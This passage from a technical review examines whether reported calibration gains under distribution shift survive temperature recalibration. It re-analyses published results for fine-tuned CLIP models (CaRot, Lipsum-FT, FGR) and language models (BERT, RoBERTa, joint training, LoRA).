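The experimental support is also uneven. In simulations with 111 small networks, in-domain ECE and $1/\sigma_{\min}$ together correlated strongly with error on shifted data. In the CLIP experiments, adding the orthogonality term to a loss that already included the contrastive and self-distillation terms raised shifted accuracy from 62.3% to 62.6% and shifted ECE from 7.7 to 7.9 points. Nearly all of the calibration improvement came from self-distillation, without which shifted ECE was 18.0 points.

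### CaRot's lead before and after recalibration

The figures below are for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized CLIP model, and are averaged over the five ImageNet shifts. Accuracy is in percent and ECE is in points. Oh and colleagues chose each method's temperature to minimise that method's ECE on ImageNet.

| Method | Shifted accuracy | Raw ECE | Recalibrated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 57.50 | 21.86 | 12.59 |
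| LP-FT | 59.92 | 14.68 | 9.79 |
| FLYP | 59.40 | 18.36 | 12.17 |
| Lipsum-FT | 61.04 | 9.14 | 9.98 |
| CaRot | 62.55 | 7.91 | 9.31 |

CaRot's lead over each of the others is as follows.

| CaRot compared with | Accuracy lead | Raw ECE lead | Recalibrated ECE lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 5.05 | 13.95 | 3.28 |
| LP-FT | 2.63 | 6.77 | 0.48 |
| FLYP | 3.15 | 10.45 | 2.86 |
| Lipsum-FT | 1.51 | 1.23 | 0.67 |

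Recalibration removes about three-quarters of CaRot's ECE lead over standard fine-tuning and FLYP, and more than nine-tenths of its lead over LP-FT. The remaining lead is smaller than CaRot's accuracy lead in all four comparisons. If the models are overconfident in every bin, it follows that CaRot's average confidence on shifted data is no lower than the other methods', so its higher accuracy is enough to explain its lower ECE.

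That reading slightly overstates the effect of accuracy. By Yang and colleagues' formula, the effect shrinks as the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers grows. Accuracy alone would explain CaRot's whole remaining lead over LP-FT if that difference were up to 82 points, and its lead over Lipsum-FT if it were up to 56. For standard fine-tuning the limit is 35 points, so that case is uncertain. For FLYP the limit is only 9 points, and the difference is larger than that in most image classifiers, so CaRot probably keeps a small real advantage over FLYP.

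Even that comparison is provisional. In the NeurIPS 2024 version of Oh and colleagues' paper, the table of recalibrated ECE gives identical figures in every column for FLYP and for CLIP before fine-tuning, so one of the two rows must be a copying error. The correct recalibrated figures are therefore missing for either FLYP or the original CLIP, which had the lowest raw ECE of all on shifted data, at 7.36.

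Temperature scaling worsened the calibration of CaRot and Lipsum-FT under shift. Oh and colleagues suggest that self-distillation had already adjusted CaRot's confidence image by image. But CaRot also appears underconfident in-domain. Its accuracy drops by 9 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, yet its ECE before scaling falls from 4.7 to 3.7. Scaling raised its ECE on four of the shifted datasets and lowered it on ImageNet-R, where CaRot is most accurate. A temperature below 1, which raises confidence everywhere, would produce that pattern.

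### Shift by shift

The averages hide large differences between datasets. Each cell below gives CaRot's lead in recalibrated ECE, then its lead in accuracy, both in points. A negative number means CaRot did worse.

| Shifted dataset | Standard fine-tuning | LP-FT | FLYP | Lipsum-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.6 / 2.5 | −0.2 / 1.4 | 1.1 / 1.4 | 0.7 / 0.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.5 / 7.6 | 0.4 / 4.9 | 1.0 / 6.4 | −0.2 / 1.8 |
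| ImageNet-A | 2.8 / 7.6 | −0.7 / 2.3 | 2.7 / 3.1 | −0.8 / 1.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 6.1 / 3.6 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 3.6 / 1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 4.5 / 4.0 | 0.6 / 2.2 | 3.9 / 1.7 | −0.1 / 2.2 |

ImageNet-Sketch is the clearest case of a calibration gain that accuracy cannot explain. CaRot's ECE there is 6.1 points lower than standard fine-tuning's, while its accuracy is only 3.6 points higher. If both models are overconfident in every bin, CaRot's average confidence on sketches is 60.7% and the standard model's is 63.2%, even though both had their confidence corrected on photographs. Lower confidence on unfamiliar images is what "better calibrated under shift" should mean. CaRot's ECE lead also exceeds its accuracy lead by more than 2 points against FLYP and Lipsum-FT, but not against LP-FT.

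On ImageNet-A, LP-FT and Lipsum-FT are better calibrated than CaRot after recalibration, although they are less accurate. With 7,500 images, differences of 0.7 or 0.8 points could be due to chance.

The comparison of averages needs care because of ImageNet-R, where CaRot leads standard fine-tuning by 7.6 points in accuracy but only 0.5 in ECE. Every method has a recalibrated ECE of about 4 or 5 points on this dataset, and some may be underconfident on part of it, where extra correct answers would raise ECE. A large accuracy lead on ImageNet-R cannot explain an ECE lead on ObjectNet, but averaging lets the two offset each other. Without ImageNet-R, CaRot's average leads over standard fine-tuning are 4.0 points in ECE and 4.4 in accuracy, so the conclusion holds, but narrowly.

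Oh and colleagues report no error bars for these experiments. Nam and colleagues trained each of their models five times, and the standard deviation of ECE between runs was mostly 0.1 to 0.4 points per dataset. An average lead of 0.48 points over LP-FT is too close to that variation to count as established.

### What self-distillation does to confidence

Oh and colleagues also varied the self-distillation weight while keeping the rest of CaRot fixed, which is the closest their paper comes to a controlled experiment on the level of confidence.

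| Weight | In-domain accuracy | In-domain ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.51 | 6.51 | 59.51 | 18.03 |
| 0.5 | 83.07 | 4.82 | 61.38 | 13.77 |
| 1.0 | 83.23 | 3.88 | 62.21 | 9.97 |
| 1.5 | 83.13 | 4.70 | 62.55 | 7.91 |
| 2.0 | 82.72 | 6.34 | 62.54 | 7.81 |

As the weight increases, in-domain ECE falls until the weight reaches 1.0 and then rises, while shifted ECE keeps falling. This would happen if the model's confidence fell steadily, because the model would go from overconfident to underconfident in-domain but stay overconfident on the harder shifted data. On shifted data, accuracy plus ECE, which is an upper bound on mean confidence, falls from 77.5% to 70.4% as the weight goes from 0 to 2.0.

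From 1.0 to 1.5, shifted accuracy rises by only 0.3 points but ECE falls by 2.1. That step decides whether CaRot beats its closest rival on raw ECE. At weight 1.0, which has the best in-domain ECE, CaRot's shifted ECE would be 9.97 points, worse than Lipsum-FT's 9.14. Oh and colleagues chose 1.5 for the sake of the smallest singular value. (A more detailed version of this table in their appendix gives different figures at 1.5, which match the model trained without the orthogonality term.)

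Adding label smoothing to the version without self-distillation barely changes shifted accuracy (59.5% to 59.6%) but lowers shifted ECE from 18.0 to 12.6 points. The reduction must come almost entirely from lower confidence. Self-distillation also adds three points of accuracy, and the result on sketches suggests that it helps confidence follow accuracy. Oh and colleagues did not recalibrate the models in this experiment, so it cannot measure the size of the latter effect.

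### Near matches in accuracy

In the same paper, the four fine-tuned versions of the smaller CLIP model, a ResNet-50, happen to have almost the same accuracy, both in-domain and on shifted data. Accuracy therefore can't explain differences in their raw ECEs.

| Method | In-domain accuracy | In-domain ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 59.83 | 6.24 | 42.52 | 9.55 |
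| Standard fine-tuning | 76.21 | 9.83 | 41.97 | 28.04 |
| LP-FT | 76.25 | 10.42 | 41.62 | 32.74 |
| FLYP | 76.16 | 5.16 | 42.70 | 21.27 |
| CaRot | 76.12 | 4.71 | 42.71 | 17.14 |

Shifted ECE ranges from 17 to 33 points at nearly equal accuracy, so the methods differ in confidence. About 5 points of CaRot's 11-point ECE advantage over standard fine-tuning already exist in-domain, where temperature scaling could correct them. How much of the rest would survive recalibration is unknown, because Oh and colleagues give no recalibrated figures for this model. Fine-tuning raised in-domain accuracy by 16 points but left shifted accuracy unchanged, and even CaRot ended up with almost twice the shifted ECE of the original model.

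CaRot's row contains an error. It gives the same ECE, 34.35 points, for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, and its five cells average 21.1, not the 17.1 in the last column. If the average is right, the ImageNet-Sketch ECE should be about 14.6, but if the cell is right, CaRot's average lead over FLYP shrinks from 4.1 points to 0.2. A copying error in the cell seems more likely, since 34.35 would put CaRot far behind FLYP's 20.2 on ImageNet-Sketch even though it leads on the other four datasets.

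Averaging the weights of the standard fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with CLIP's original weights gives another near match to CaRot in shifted accuracy (62.4% against 62.6%), but the averaged model's raw ECE is 12.1 points against CaRot's 7.9. For ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP model they tested, Oh and colleagues swap the rows for standard fine-tuning and LP-FT between their summary and detailed tables, so it is unclear which method had a shifted ECE of 20.4 points and which had 25.2.

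### Lipsum-FT's own figures

Nam and colleagues measured accuracy and raw ECE on four of the same five shifts, all except ObjectNet, with the same size of CLIP model. The two papers' averages over those four datasets differ a good deal.

| Model | Accuracy, Nam | Accuracy, Oh | Raw ECE, Nam | Raw ECE, Oh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 59.3 | 59.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 57.1 | 58.7 | 13.4 | 20.4 |
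| Lipsum-FT | 62.7 | 62.7 | 6.4 | 8.1 |

The first row involves no training, so the 2.7-point difference cannot come from random seeds or learning rates. It must come from the evaluation, perhaps from the text templates or the bins, and it is more than twice CaRot's raw lead over Lipsum-FT. For standard fine-tuning the gap grows to 7 points, and training contributes too, since Oh and colleagues used three times the learning rate. The size of a robust method's advantage therefore depends heavily on how the researchers trained the baseline.

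The two papers report the same accuracies for Lipsum-FT on ImageNet and all four shifts, but their ECEs differ. This suggests that Oh and colleagues took the accuracies from the earlier paper and measured ECE on their own Lipsum-FT model. If so, the Lipsum-FT row in their tables combines results from two models, and the small leads over Lipsum-FT mean even less.

The papers also disagree about LP-FT. Nam and colleagues found it less accurate than standard fine-tuning on the four shifts (53.3% versus 57.1%). In Oh and colleagues' main table it is more accurate (61.3% versus 58.7%), and another of their tables gives LP-FT's accuracy as 59.4%. Standard fine-tuning of CLIP starts from a head built from text vectors, so it avoids the random head that LP-FT was designed to deal with.

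Nam and colleagues did not recalibrate, but doing so would probably change little in their comparison of Lipsum-FT with plain distillation, which penalises differences between the class probabilities of the fine-tuned model and the original CLIP. Both methods have an in-domain ECE below 1 point on ImageNet and on DomainNet, so temperatures fitted in-domain would be close to 1 and the raw ECEs under shift would be close to the recalibrated ones.

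On DomainNet's four shifts, Lipsum-FT averages 59.1% accuracy and an ECE of 8.1 points, while distillation averages 56.3% and 11.1. Lipsum-FT's leads in accuracy and ECE are thus about equal, at 2.8 and 3.0 points. On the four ImageNet shifts, its average accuracy is 3.1 points higher but its average ECE is only 0.9 points lower, and distillation has the lower ECE on three of the four datasets. Nam and colleagues conclude that Lipsum-FT is superior in quantifying uncertainty. Its log loss is lower than distillation's on all eight shifts, but log loss also improves with accuracy and refinement, and there is little sign in the ECEs of a calibration advantage beyond what accuracy brings.

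### Other training methods with recalibrated results

Zhang and colleagues report ECE under shift before and after temperature scaling. Their method, FGR, filters fine detail out of some training images and blocks updates that would harm in-domain calibration. The table compares FGR with plain cross-entropy training, with the cross-entropy result first in each cell.

| Test data | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Recalibrated ECE |
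|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 34.2 / 34.0 | 36.5 / 20.4 | 15.1 / 13.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.1 / 75.1 | 23.5 / 9.0 | 17.2 / 9.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 48.4 / 52.7 | 41.2 / 8.5 | 13.3 / 7.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 24.3 / 24.0 | 25.8 / 12.4 | 36.2 / 11.2 |

Office-Home contains pictures of household objects in four styles. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on three styles and tested it on the fourth, holding out each style in turn. The methods' accuracy is almost equal, and the ECE lead falls from 16.0 points to 1.2 after recalibration. This comparison comes closest to controlling for both accuracy and in-domain confidence, and very little of the calibration advantage remains.

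The advantage survives better in the other three rows, which are for networks trained from scratch and tested on artificially corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, FGR keeps a calibration lead of 7.3 points with only 1.1 points more accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, temperature scaling makes the cross-entropy network's calibration much worse, and FGR's lead grows from 13 points to 25. Corruption mostly alters fine detail, which FGR trains the network to ignore, so these tests suit the method unusually well.

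Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks on three datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. On animal photographs from new camera locations, cross-entropy had a raw ECE of 15.0 points, against 3.5 for mixup, which trains on blends of two images. After temperature scaling, cross-entropy had 3.6 and mixup 3.9. On satellite images, scaling shrank the gap between the two methods from 17 points to 0.2. But on tissue slides from a new hospital, mixup's ECE was still 4.1 points lower after scaling, and its accuracy was 1.5 points higher. The standard validation sets in WILDS are themselves shifted, and if the temperatures were fitted on those, the recalibrated figures are better than in-domain temperatures would give.

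Much recent work on calibrating CLIP concerns prompt tuning, which freezes the encoders and learns only a few text-input vectors. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 2.0 points on four ImageNet shifts, compared with 3.0 for its baseline and 3.9 for zero-shot CLIP. These averages cover only some of the classes, so each test set is smaller. With 5,000 images and 15 equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 60% accuracy would still have an ECE of about 2.1 points from sampling noise alone, so a one-point difference at this level is hard to interpret without knowing the noise floor.

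In *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjust confidence after fine-tuning. Their method rescales each prediction according to how far the fine-tuned model's logits differ from those of the original CLIP. They report better calibration across 11 datasets and five fine-tuning methods, including under shift. The rescaling never changes the chosen class, so accuracy cannot explain the gain. The method requires running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one, but it would be a strong baseline for robust methods such as Lipsum-FT, which make the same comparison with the original model during training.

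### Federated tuning of CLIP

In federated learning, many clients (such as hospitals or phones) train on their own data and send only model updates to a server, which averages them. Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025), in *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, found that prompt tuning is much worse calibrated in this setting than in ordinary training. With CoOp, a standard prompt-tuning method, ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.9 points to 9.3. Methods that modify the encoders did better. One of them, LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weights, had an ECE of 6.7 and an accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 8.9 and 74.2% for the best-calibrated prompt method.

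LoRA's accuracy lead is over four times its ECE lead, so these figures are weak evidence of better calibration. Sample size may matter even more. In these experiments, Singha and colleagues computed ECE separately for each of 100 clients and averaged the results. If the clients divide CIFAR's 10,000 test images between them, each has about 100. The last column below shows the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model on 100 images spread evenly over five bins. PromptFL is the federated version of CoOp.

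| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PromptFL | 92.4 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, LoRA | 97.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100, PromptFL | 72.4 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-100, LoRA | 83.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The assumption that predictions spread over five bins is only a guess, so the close agreement may be partly luck. But noise of this size could produce most of the reported ECE and its apparent dependence on accuracy. Such noise would also explain why adding calibration penalties during training barely helped. Some of the increase may be real, because clients hold different mixes of classes, and overconfidence on one client's images cannot cancel underconfidence on another's.

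A second experiment gave different image styles to different clients, with far fewer clients, and the methods nearly matched in accuracy. LoRA had 93.1% accuracy and an ECE of 2.4 points, against 92.9% and 2.3 points for the best prompt method. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, had 93.1% accuracy and an ECE of 1.9 points. At nearly equal accuracy, changing the encoders therefore lowered ECE by about 0.4 points with DoRA and did not lower it with LoRA. Singha and colleagues plotted ECE over a range of temperatures but did not compare the methods at temperatures fitted in-domain.

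### Training losses and pretraining across 420 models

The broadest evidence on recalibration comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who varied the training loss and the starting point but did not test robust fine-tuning methods as such. For each of eight tasks, from animal photographs to mammograms, they trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned four or five large pretrained models, including CLIP. They trained each model with five losses: cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss, a penalty on overly certain predictions, and label smoothing combined with that penalty.

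Among networks trained from scratch, before recalibration, the combined loss had the lowest shifted ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. The losses produced similar accuracy, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. After recalibration, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy. The same was true of fine-tuned models, where the combined loss had been best on six of the eight tasks before recalibration. For these losses, then, the advantage came mostly from a better overall level of confidence, which recalibration corrects equally well.

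The calibration advantage of starting from a pretrained model did survive, whichever calibrator Roschewitz and colleagues applied. In a further test, they attributed it to pretraining rather than to the models' larger size. This fits the idea that preserving good features can help calibration as well as accuracy. But the pretrained models also classified shifted images more accurately, and Roschewitz and colleagues did not compare models at equal accuracy, so part of this advantage may come from higher accuracy, as with CaRot.

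## Language models: do reported calibration advantages survive?

Accuracy differences explain less of the reported calibration advantages for language models than they did for CLIP, because most comparisons on text involve methods within a point or two of each other in accuracy on shifted data. Recalibration is the most important control, but few papers apply it. When researchers include a temperature-scaled baseline, it removes most of the reported advantage. At least one advantage looks too large for temperature scaling to remove. A model that continued its pretraining task during fine-tuning stayed calibrated on tweets, while a model with standard fine-tuning was badly overconfident.

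### What counts as confidence

Researchers get a confidence from a language model in several ways, and a temperature can adjust only some of them.

| Kind of confidence | Where it comes from | What a fitted temperature does |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | Softmax over the logits of a classification head, one per label | Rescales confidence and leaves the answer unchanged |
| Answer-letter probability | Softmax over the model's logits for the tokens A, B, C and D | The same |
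| Sampled agreement | The share of repeated answers that match | Nothing directly, because there are no logits to divide |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes in its answer | Nothing directly, for the same reason |

Raising a model's sampling temperature makes its answers more varied, which lowers agreement, but it can also change the most common answer and therefore the accuracy. A researcher can rescale a stated confidence by converting it to log odds, dividing by $T$ and converting back. With $T = 2$, a stated 80% falls to 67%, a stated 30% rises to 40%, and 100% stays at 100%, so this can't help a model that claims certainty about everything. A curve fitted in-domain, from each stated value to the accuracy observed at that value, would work better.

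The comparisons below all use class probabilities or answer-letter probabilities, so the researchers could have recalibrated every model at almost no cost.

### BERT and RoBERTa in 2020

BERT and RoBERTa are language models from Google and Facebook, pretrained by filling in masked words. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned both on three tasks and tested each task on in-domain and shifted data:

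- **Inference:** does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? The models trained on SNLI and met MNLI, which covers more varied kinds of text, as shifted data.
- **Paraphrase:** do two texts mean the same? The in-domain set, QQP, has pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the shifted set, TwitterPPDB, has pairs of tweets.
- **Common sense:** which of four continuations of a sentence is most plausible? The in-domain set is SWAG. The shifted set, HellaSWAG, is a harder version whose makers selected its wrong answers to fool language models.

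"Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers" concludes that pretrained models are much better calibrated under shift than older networks without pretraining. On HellaSWAG, RoBERTa's ECE was 11.9 points, against 40.4 for the smaller of two older networks. RoBERTa was also 9 points more accurate, which can explain at most a third of that difference. On MNLI, accuracy could explain the whole difference between RoBERTa and the larger older network, since RoBERTa was 18 points more accurate and its ECE was 9 points lower. On tweets, the larger older network had the lowest ECE of the four models, at 8.4 points, so the pretrained models had no advantage.

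Desai and Durrett then fitted a temperature for each model on in-domain data, which lowered in-domain ECE to between 0.8 and 1.1 points in all six cases. The table gives the results of using the same temperature on shifted data, alongside those for an oracle temperature fitted on the shifted data itself. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model and shifted data | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Recalibrated ECE | In-domain temperature | Oracle temperature |
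|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 73.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| BERT, TwitterPPDB | 87.6 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 1.34 | 2.91 |
| BERT, HellaSWAG | 34.5 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 0.99 | 3.61 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 78.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| RoBERTa, TwitterPPDB | 86.7 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| RoBERTa, HellaSWAG | 41.7 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 1.10 | 2.77 |

In-domain temperature scaling more than halved RoBERTa's ECE on MNLI, where the in-domain and oracle temperatures were nearly equal. It had little effect on the other two datasets, where the oracle temperatures were two to three and a half times the in-domain ones. When RoBERTa labels a pair of tweets with 95% confidence, the in-domain temperature lowers that to 89% and the oracle temperature lowers it to 74%.

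Desai and Durrett suggest that the best temperature for a dataset may be closely related to how far it has shifted. If so, the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of the shift. RoBERTa lost 41 points of accuracy between SWAG and HellaSWAG but only 4 between Quora questions and tweets, yet the oracle temperature was almost the same for both shifts.

They also tried label smoothing, with a target of 0.9 for the correct label, and recommend it for shifted data. For RoBERTa, it cut ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9 points to 2.1 but raised ECE on SWAG from 1.8 to 8.8. Smoothing lowers confidence, so the smoothed model was probably underconfident on SWAG, the in-domain data. Correcting an underconfidence of about 9 points would raise its confidence on HellaSWAG by a similar amount and bring its ECE there to about 11 points, about the same as the recalibrated standard model. On MNLI, smoothing made RoBERTa's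 raw ECE slightly worse, and on tweets it helped by less than a point.

Their own recalibration of the smoothed models does not settle the matter, because it raised in-domain ECE in all six cases, for example from 8.8 to 11.4 points for RoBERTa on SWAG. A temperature that fits in-domain data well should not raise in-domain ECE. One possible cause is that they fitted the temperature to the smoothed targets, which would have kept the models underconfident. They also give no accuracies for the smoothed models.

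### Keeping what pretraining taught

He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, argued that fine-tuned models become overconfident because they forget what they learned in pretraining. They first tested RoBERTa on its original task of guessing masked words. Across seven text collections, its ECE was between 2.7 and 7.5 points with 15% of words masked, and between 4.3 and 10.1 with 50% masked. They then fine-tuned it to detect paraphrases. After three passes through the training data, its confidence on unrelated Wikipedia passages had risen to nearly 100%.

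Good calibration on masked words doesn't guarantee good calibration on another task, so He and colleagues tested their hypothesis directly. They compared standard fine-tuning with methods that hold on to the pretrained model in different ways:

- **Adapters** insert small trainable modules between frozen layers.
- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds a trainable product $BA$ of two thin matrices.
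- **Prefix tuning** trains a few extra vectors that the frozen attention layers read along with the text.
- **Decay towards pretrained weights** adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$, where $w_0$ are the original weights.
- **Mixout** resets a random 90% of the weights to their original values at each training step.
- **Joint training** continues the masked-word task during fine-tuning, with the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked words}}$.

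Joint training has two main versions. JL-D masks words in the fine-tuning data, while JL-P masks words in Wikipedia text, which was part of RoBERTa's pretraining data. JL-P also penalises differences between the model's predictions and those of the original RoBERTa. Both versions penalise the size of the model's internal representation of each input.

He and colleagues used the same model, datasets and test splits as Desai and Durrett, so the second row below can serve as a recalibrated baseline. The other rows show raw results from He and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, averaged over five runs.

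| Method | SNLI | MNLI (shifted) | QQP | TwitterPPDB (shifted) | SWAG | HellaSWAG (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.9 / 2.2 | 79.9 / 4.1 | 91.3 / 2.4 | 86.2 / 10.1 | 84.0 / 1.4 | 43.0 / 8.8 |
| Standard, recalibrated (Desai and Durrett) | 91.2 / 0.8 | 78.8 / 1.5 | 91.1 / 0.9 | 86.7 / 7.9 | 82.5 / 0.8 | 41.7 / 11.2 |
| Adapters | 91.3 / 1.3 | 79.2 / 2.0 | 90.2 / 1.4 | 85.6 / 9.8 | 82.4 / 3.3 | 43.9 / 11.1 |
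| LoRA | 89.9 / 1.3 | 77.5 / 1.7 | 88.5 / 1.1 | 85.5 / 8.6 | 80.0 / 5.1 | 43.2 / 4.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 89.1 / 1.7 | 76.1 / 1.5 | 87.7 / 1.5 | 85.3 / 8.0 | 80.7 / 4.2 | 42.9 / 5.8 |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 91.1 / 1.7 | 78.4 / 0.9 | 90.0 / 1.3 | 85.3 / 8.0 | 84.2 / 1.3 | 42.7 / 8.2 |
| Mixout | 90.7 / 1.7 | 78.8 / 1.1 | 89.8 / 1.2 | 83.7 / 5.8 | 83.2 / 0.8 | 45.2 / 7.5 |
| JL-D | 92.0 / 0.7 | 79.9 / 1.3 | 90.4 / 0.6 | 86.7 / 6.5 | 84.5 / 0.9 | 43.8 / 7.6 |
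| JL-P | 91.7 / 1.1 | 79.4 / 1.2 | 90.5 / 0.9 | 86.5 / 1.3 | 83.5 / 1.9 | 44.8 / 5.2 |
| JL-P with label smoothing | 91.8 / 1.5 | 80.0 / 1.9 | 90.4 / 0.8 | 86.4 / 2.2 | 83.6 / 1.2 | 44.1 / 1.6 |

On shifted data, the alternative method's accuracy is within one point of standard fine-tuning's in 16 of the 24 comparisons, and lower in most of the other eight. Differences in ECE must therefore come mainly from confidence.

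On MNLI, recalibration removes the advantage. The eight alternatives have raw ECEs of 0.9 to 2.0 points, and the recalibrated standard model from 2020 has an ECE of 1.5, in the middle of that range. Differences this small mean little because the noise floor on a test set of this size is about 1 point.

The methods differ more clearly on the tweets. Adapters, LoRA, prefix tuning and weight decay have raw ECEs between 8.0 and 9.8, no better than the recalibrated standard model's 7.9. All four preserve pretrained features to some degree, so preserving features is evidently not enough to beat recalibration.

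JL-P, by contrast, has an ECE of 1.3 points on tweets, at almost the same accuracy as standard fine-tuning. It was already well calibrated on Quora questions, so an in-domain temperature would change it very little, and its ECE on tweets is more than 6 points lower than the recalibrated baseline's. Its accuracy fell from 90.5% on Quora questions to 86.5% on tweets, so with an ECE this low its average confidence must have fallen to between 85% and 88%. The standard model's accuracy fell by 5 points, while its average confidence probably rose to about 96%.

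This is the strongest evidence for a real calibration gain in the fine-tuning literature on text, although He and colleagues tuned the joint-training methods on validation sets that included shifted data and chose settings for adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning by in-domain accuracy alone. JL-P therefore had some of the benefit of an oracle temperature. But even an oracle temperature could not match its result, because standard RoBERTa needs a temperature of about 1.4 on Quora questions and 2.8 on tweets, and no single value calibrates it on both. JL-P is calibrated to within about a point on both. Joint training took 1.5 to 2 times as long as standard fine-tuning.

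The HellaSWAG result is harder to interpret. JL-P's ECE is 3.6 points lower than that of standard fine-tuning, but its higher accuracy could account for 1.8 of those points. JL-P's lead is also only slightly larger than the 3-point gap in raw ECE between the two papers' standard models (11.9 and 8.8), which differ only in details such as the learning-rate schedule.

LoRA's result on the same pair of datasets is ambiguous. Its ECE was 5.1 points on SWAG and 4.4 on HellaSWAG. If LoRA was underconfident on SWAG, correcting that would raise its ECE on HellaSWAG to about 9 points, the same as for standard fine-tuning. If it was overconfident, the correction would leave almost no calibration error on HellaSWAG. The ECEs fit both accounts, and a single reported mean confidence would have shown which was right.

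With label smoothing, JL-P's ECE fell from 5.2 to 1.6 points on HellaSWAG but rose slightly on the other two shifted sets. The improvement on HellaSWAG may have little to do with smoothing, because the smoothed version for that task also had a learning rate five times as high, masked 5% of words instead of 30%, and had a representation penalty 100,000 times as strong. He et al. say this penalty acts much like a temperature fitted in-domain, so temperature scaling alone might achieve some of the improvement.

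They also report that joint training beats earlier calibration methods on all three tasks, but this is true only if a different version of joint training can be picked for each task. No single version beats mixup, one of the earlier methods, on all three. Mixup's shifted ECEs were 1.4, 4.0 and 1.9 points, in results they copied from another paper.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

LoRA is now the usual way to fine-tune large language models because it trains only a small fraction of the parameters. One might also expect it to leave models less overconfident, since it has less capacity to memorise the training data.

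Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa on SNLI with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. Mean confidence was 0.96 and ECE 1.8 points after full fine-tuning, compared with 0.80 and 14.9 points with LoRA. These ECEs appear to describe training examples, which the fully fine-tuned model had largely memorised, so the gap may not reflect calibration on unseen in-domain data. With a mean confidence of 0.96 and an ECE of 1.8 points, the fully fine-tuned model must have been right on at least 94% of the examples, but its validation accuracy was only 67%. The validation set consisted of sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, and many of the pairs were ambiguous.

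The order could reverse on new examples. If each model's mean confidence stayed the same on the validation set, full fine-tuning would be overconfident by 29 points and LoRA, with 61% accuracy, by 19. LoRA would then look ten points better calibrated despite being six points less accurate, simply because its mean confidence was lower. A paper that tested only on shifted data could easily report this as robustness.

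The low confidence may not be typical of LoRA. Steele used the same learning rate for both methods to isolate the effect of the rank constraint, whereas He and colleagues used a learning rate for LoRA 10 to 20 times as high as for full fine-tuning. A LoRA model with a low learning rate may have learned less. The calibration figures also come from one model and one training run.

A broader in-domain comparison found no consistent winner. Trojan and Gebala (2026), in *HypeLoRA*, fine-tuned the larger version of RoBERTa on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English classification tests. These are the raw ECEs for five of them, in points, with standard deviations across runs:

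| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 13.6 ± 0.8 | 12.0 ± 2.5 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative?) | 3.5 ± 1.7 | 4.6 ± 0.1 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 3.6 ± 1.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 11.1 ± 2.3 | 8.8 ± 1.2 |
| RTE (inference) | 10.4 ± 4.5 | 12.4 ± 0.7 |

LoRA also had the lower ECE on a sixth task, MNLI. The clearest difference is on QNLI, where accuracy was almost equal (92.6% for full fine-tuning and 93.1% for LoRA). Accuracy plus ECE is 99.8% for full fine-tuning, so that model was close to certain about nearly every answer. Fitting a temperature would probably correct much of this overconfidence. Trojan and Gebala did not recalibrate either method or test on shifted data. On RTE, the methods started from different weights, because the fully fine-tuned model had already been trained on MNLI.

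Their own method generates LoRA's matrices with a second small network. Its calibration improved only when they froze one of the two matrices at random values, which lowered ECE on SST-2 from 4.6 to 2.8 points but reduced accuracy by 0.4 points. On CoLA, the same change improved ECE by 2 points but reduced accuracy more than on SST-2. They attribute the better calibration to a constraint that prevents overconfidence. If that is right, temperature scaling might provide the same gain without the loss of accuracy.

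### Bayesian versions of LoRA

Ordinary LoRA learns one set of added weights. Bayesian versions learn a probability distribution over those weights, draw several sets from it and average the resulting predictions. Averaging lowers confidence most on inputs where the sampled models disagree. In principle, this allows input-specific corrections that a single temperature cannot make.

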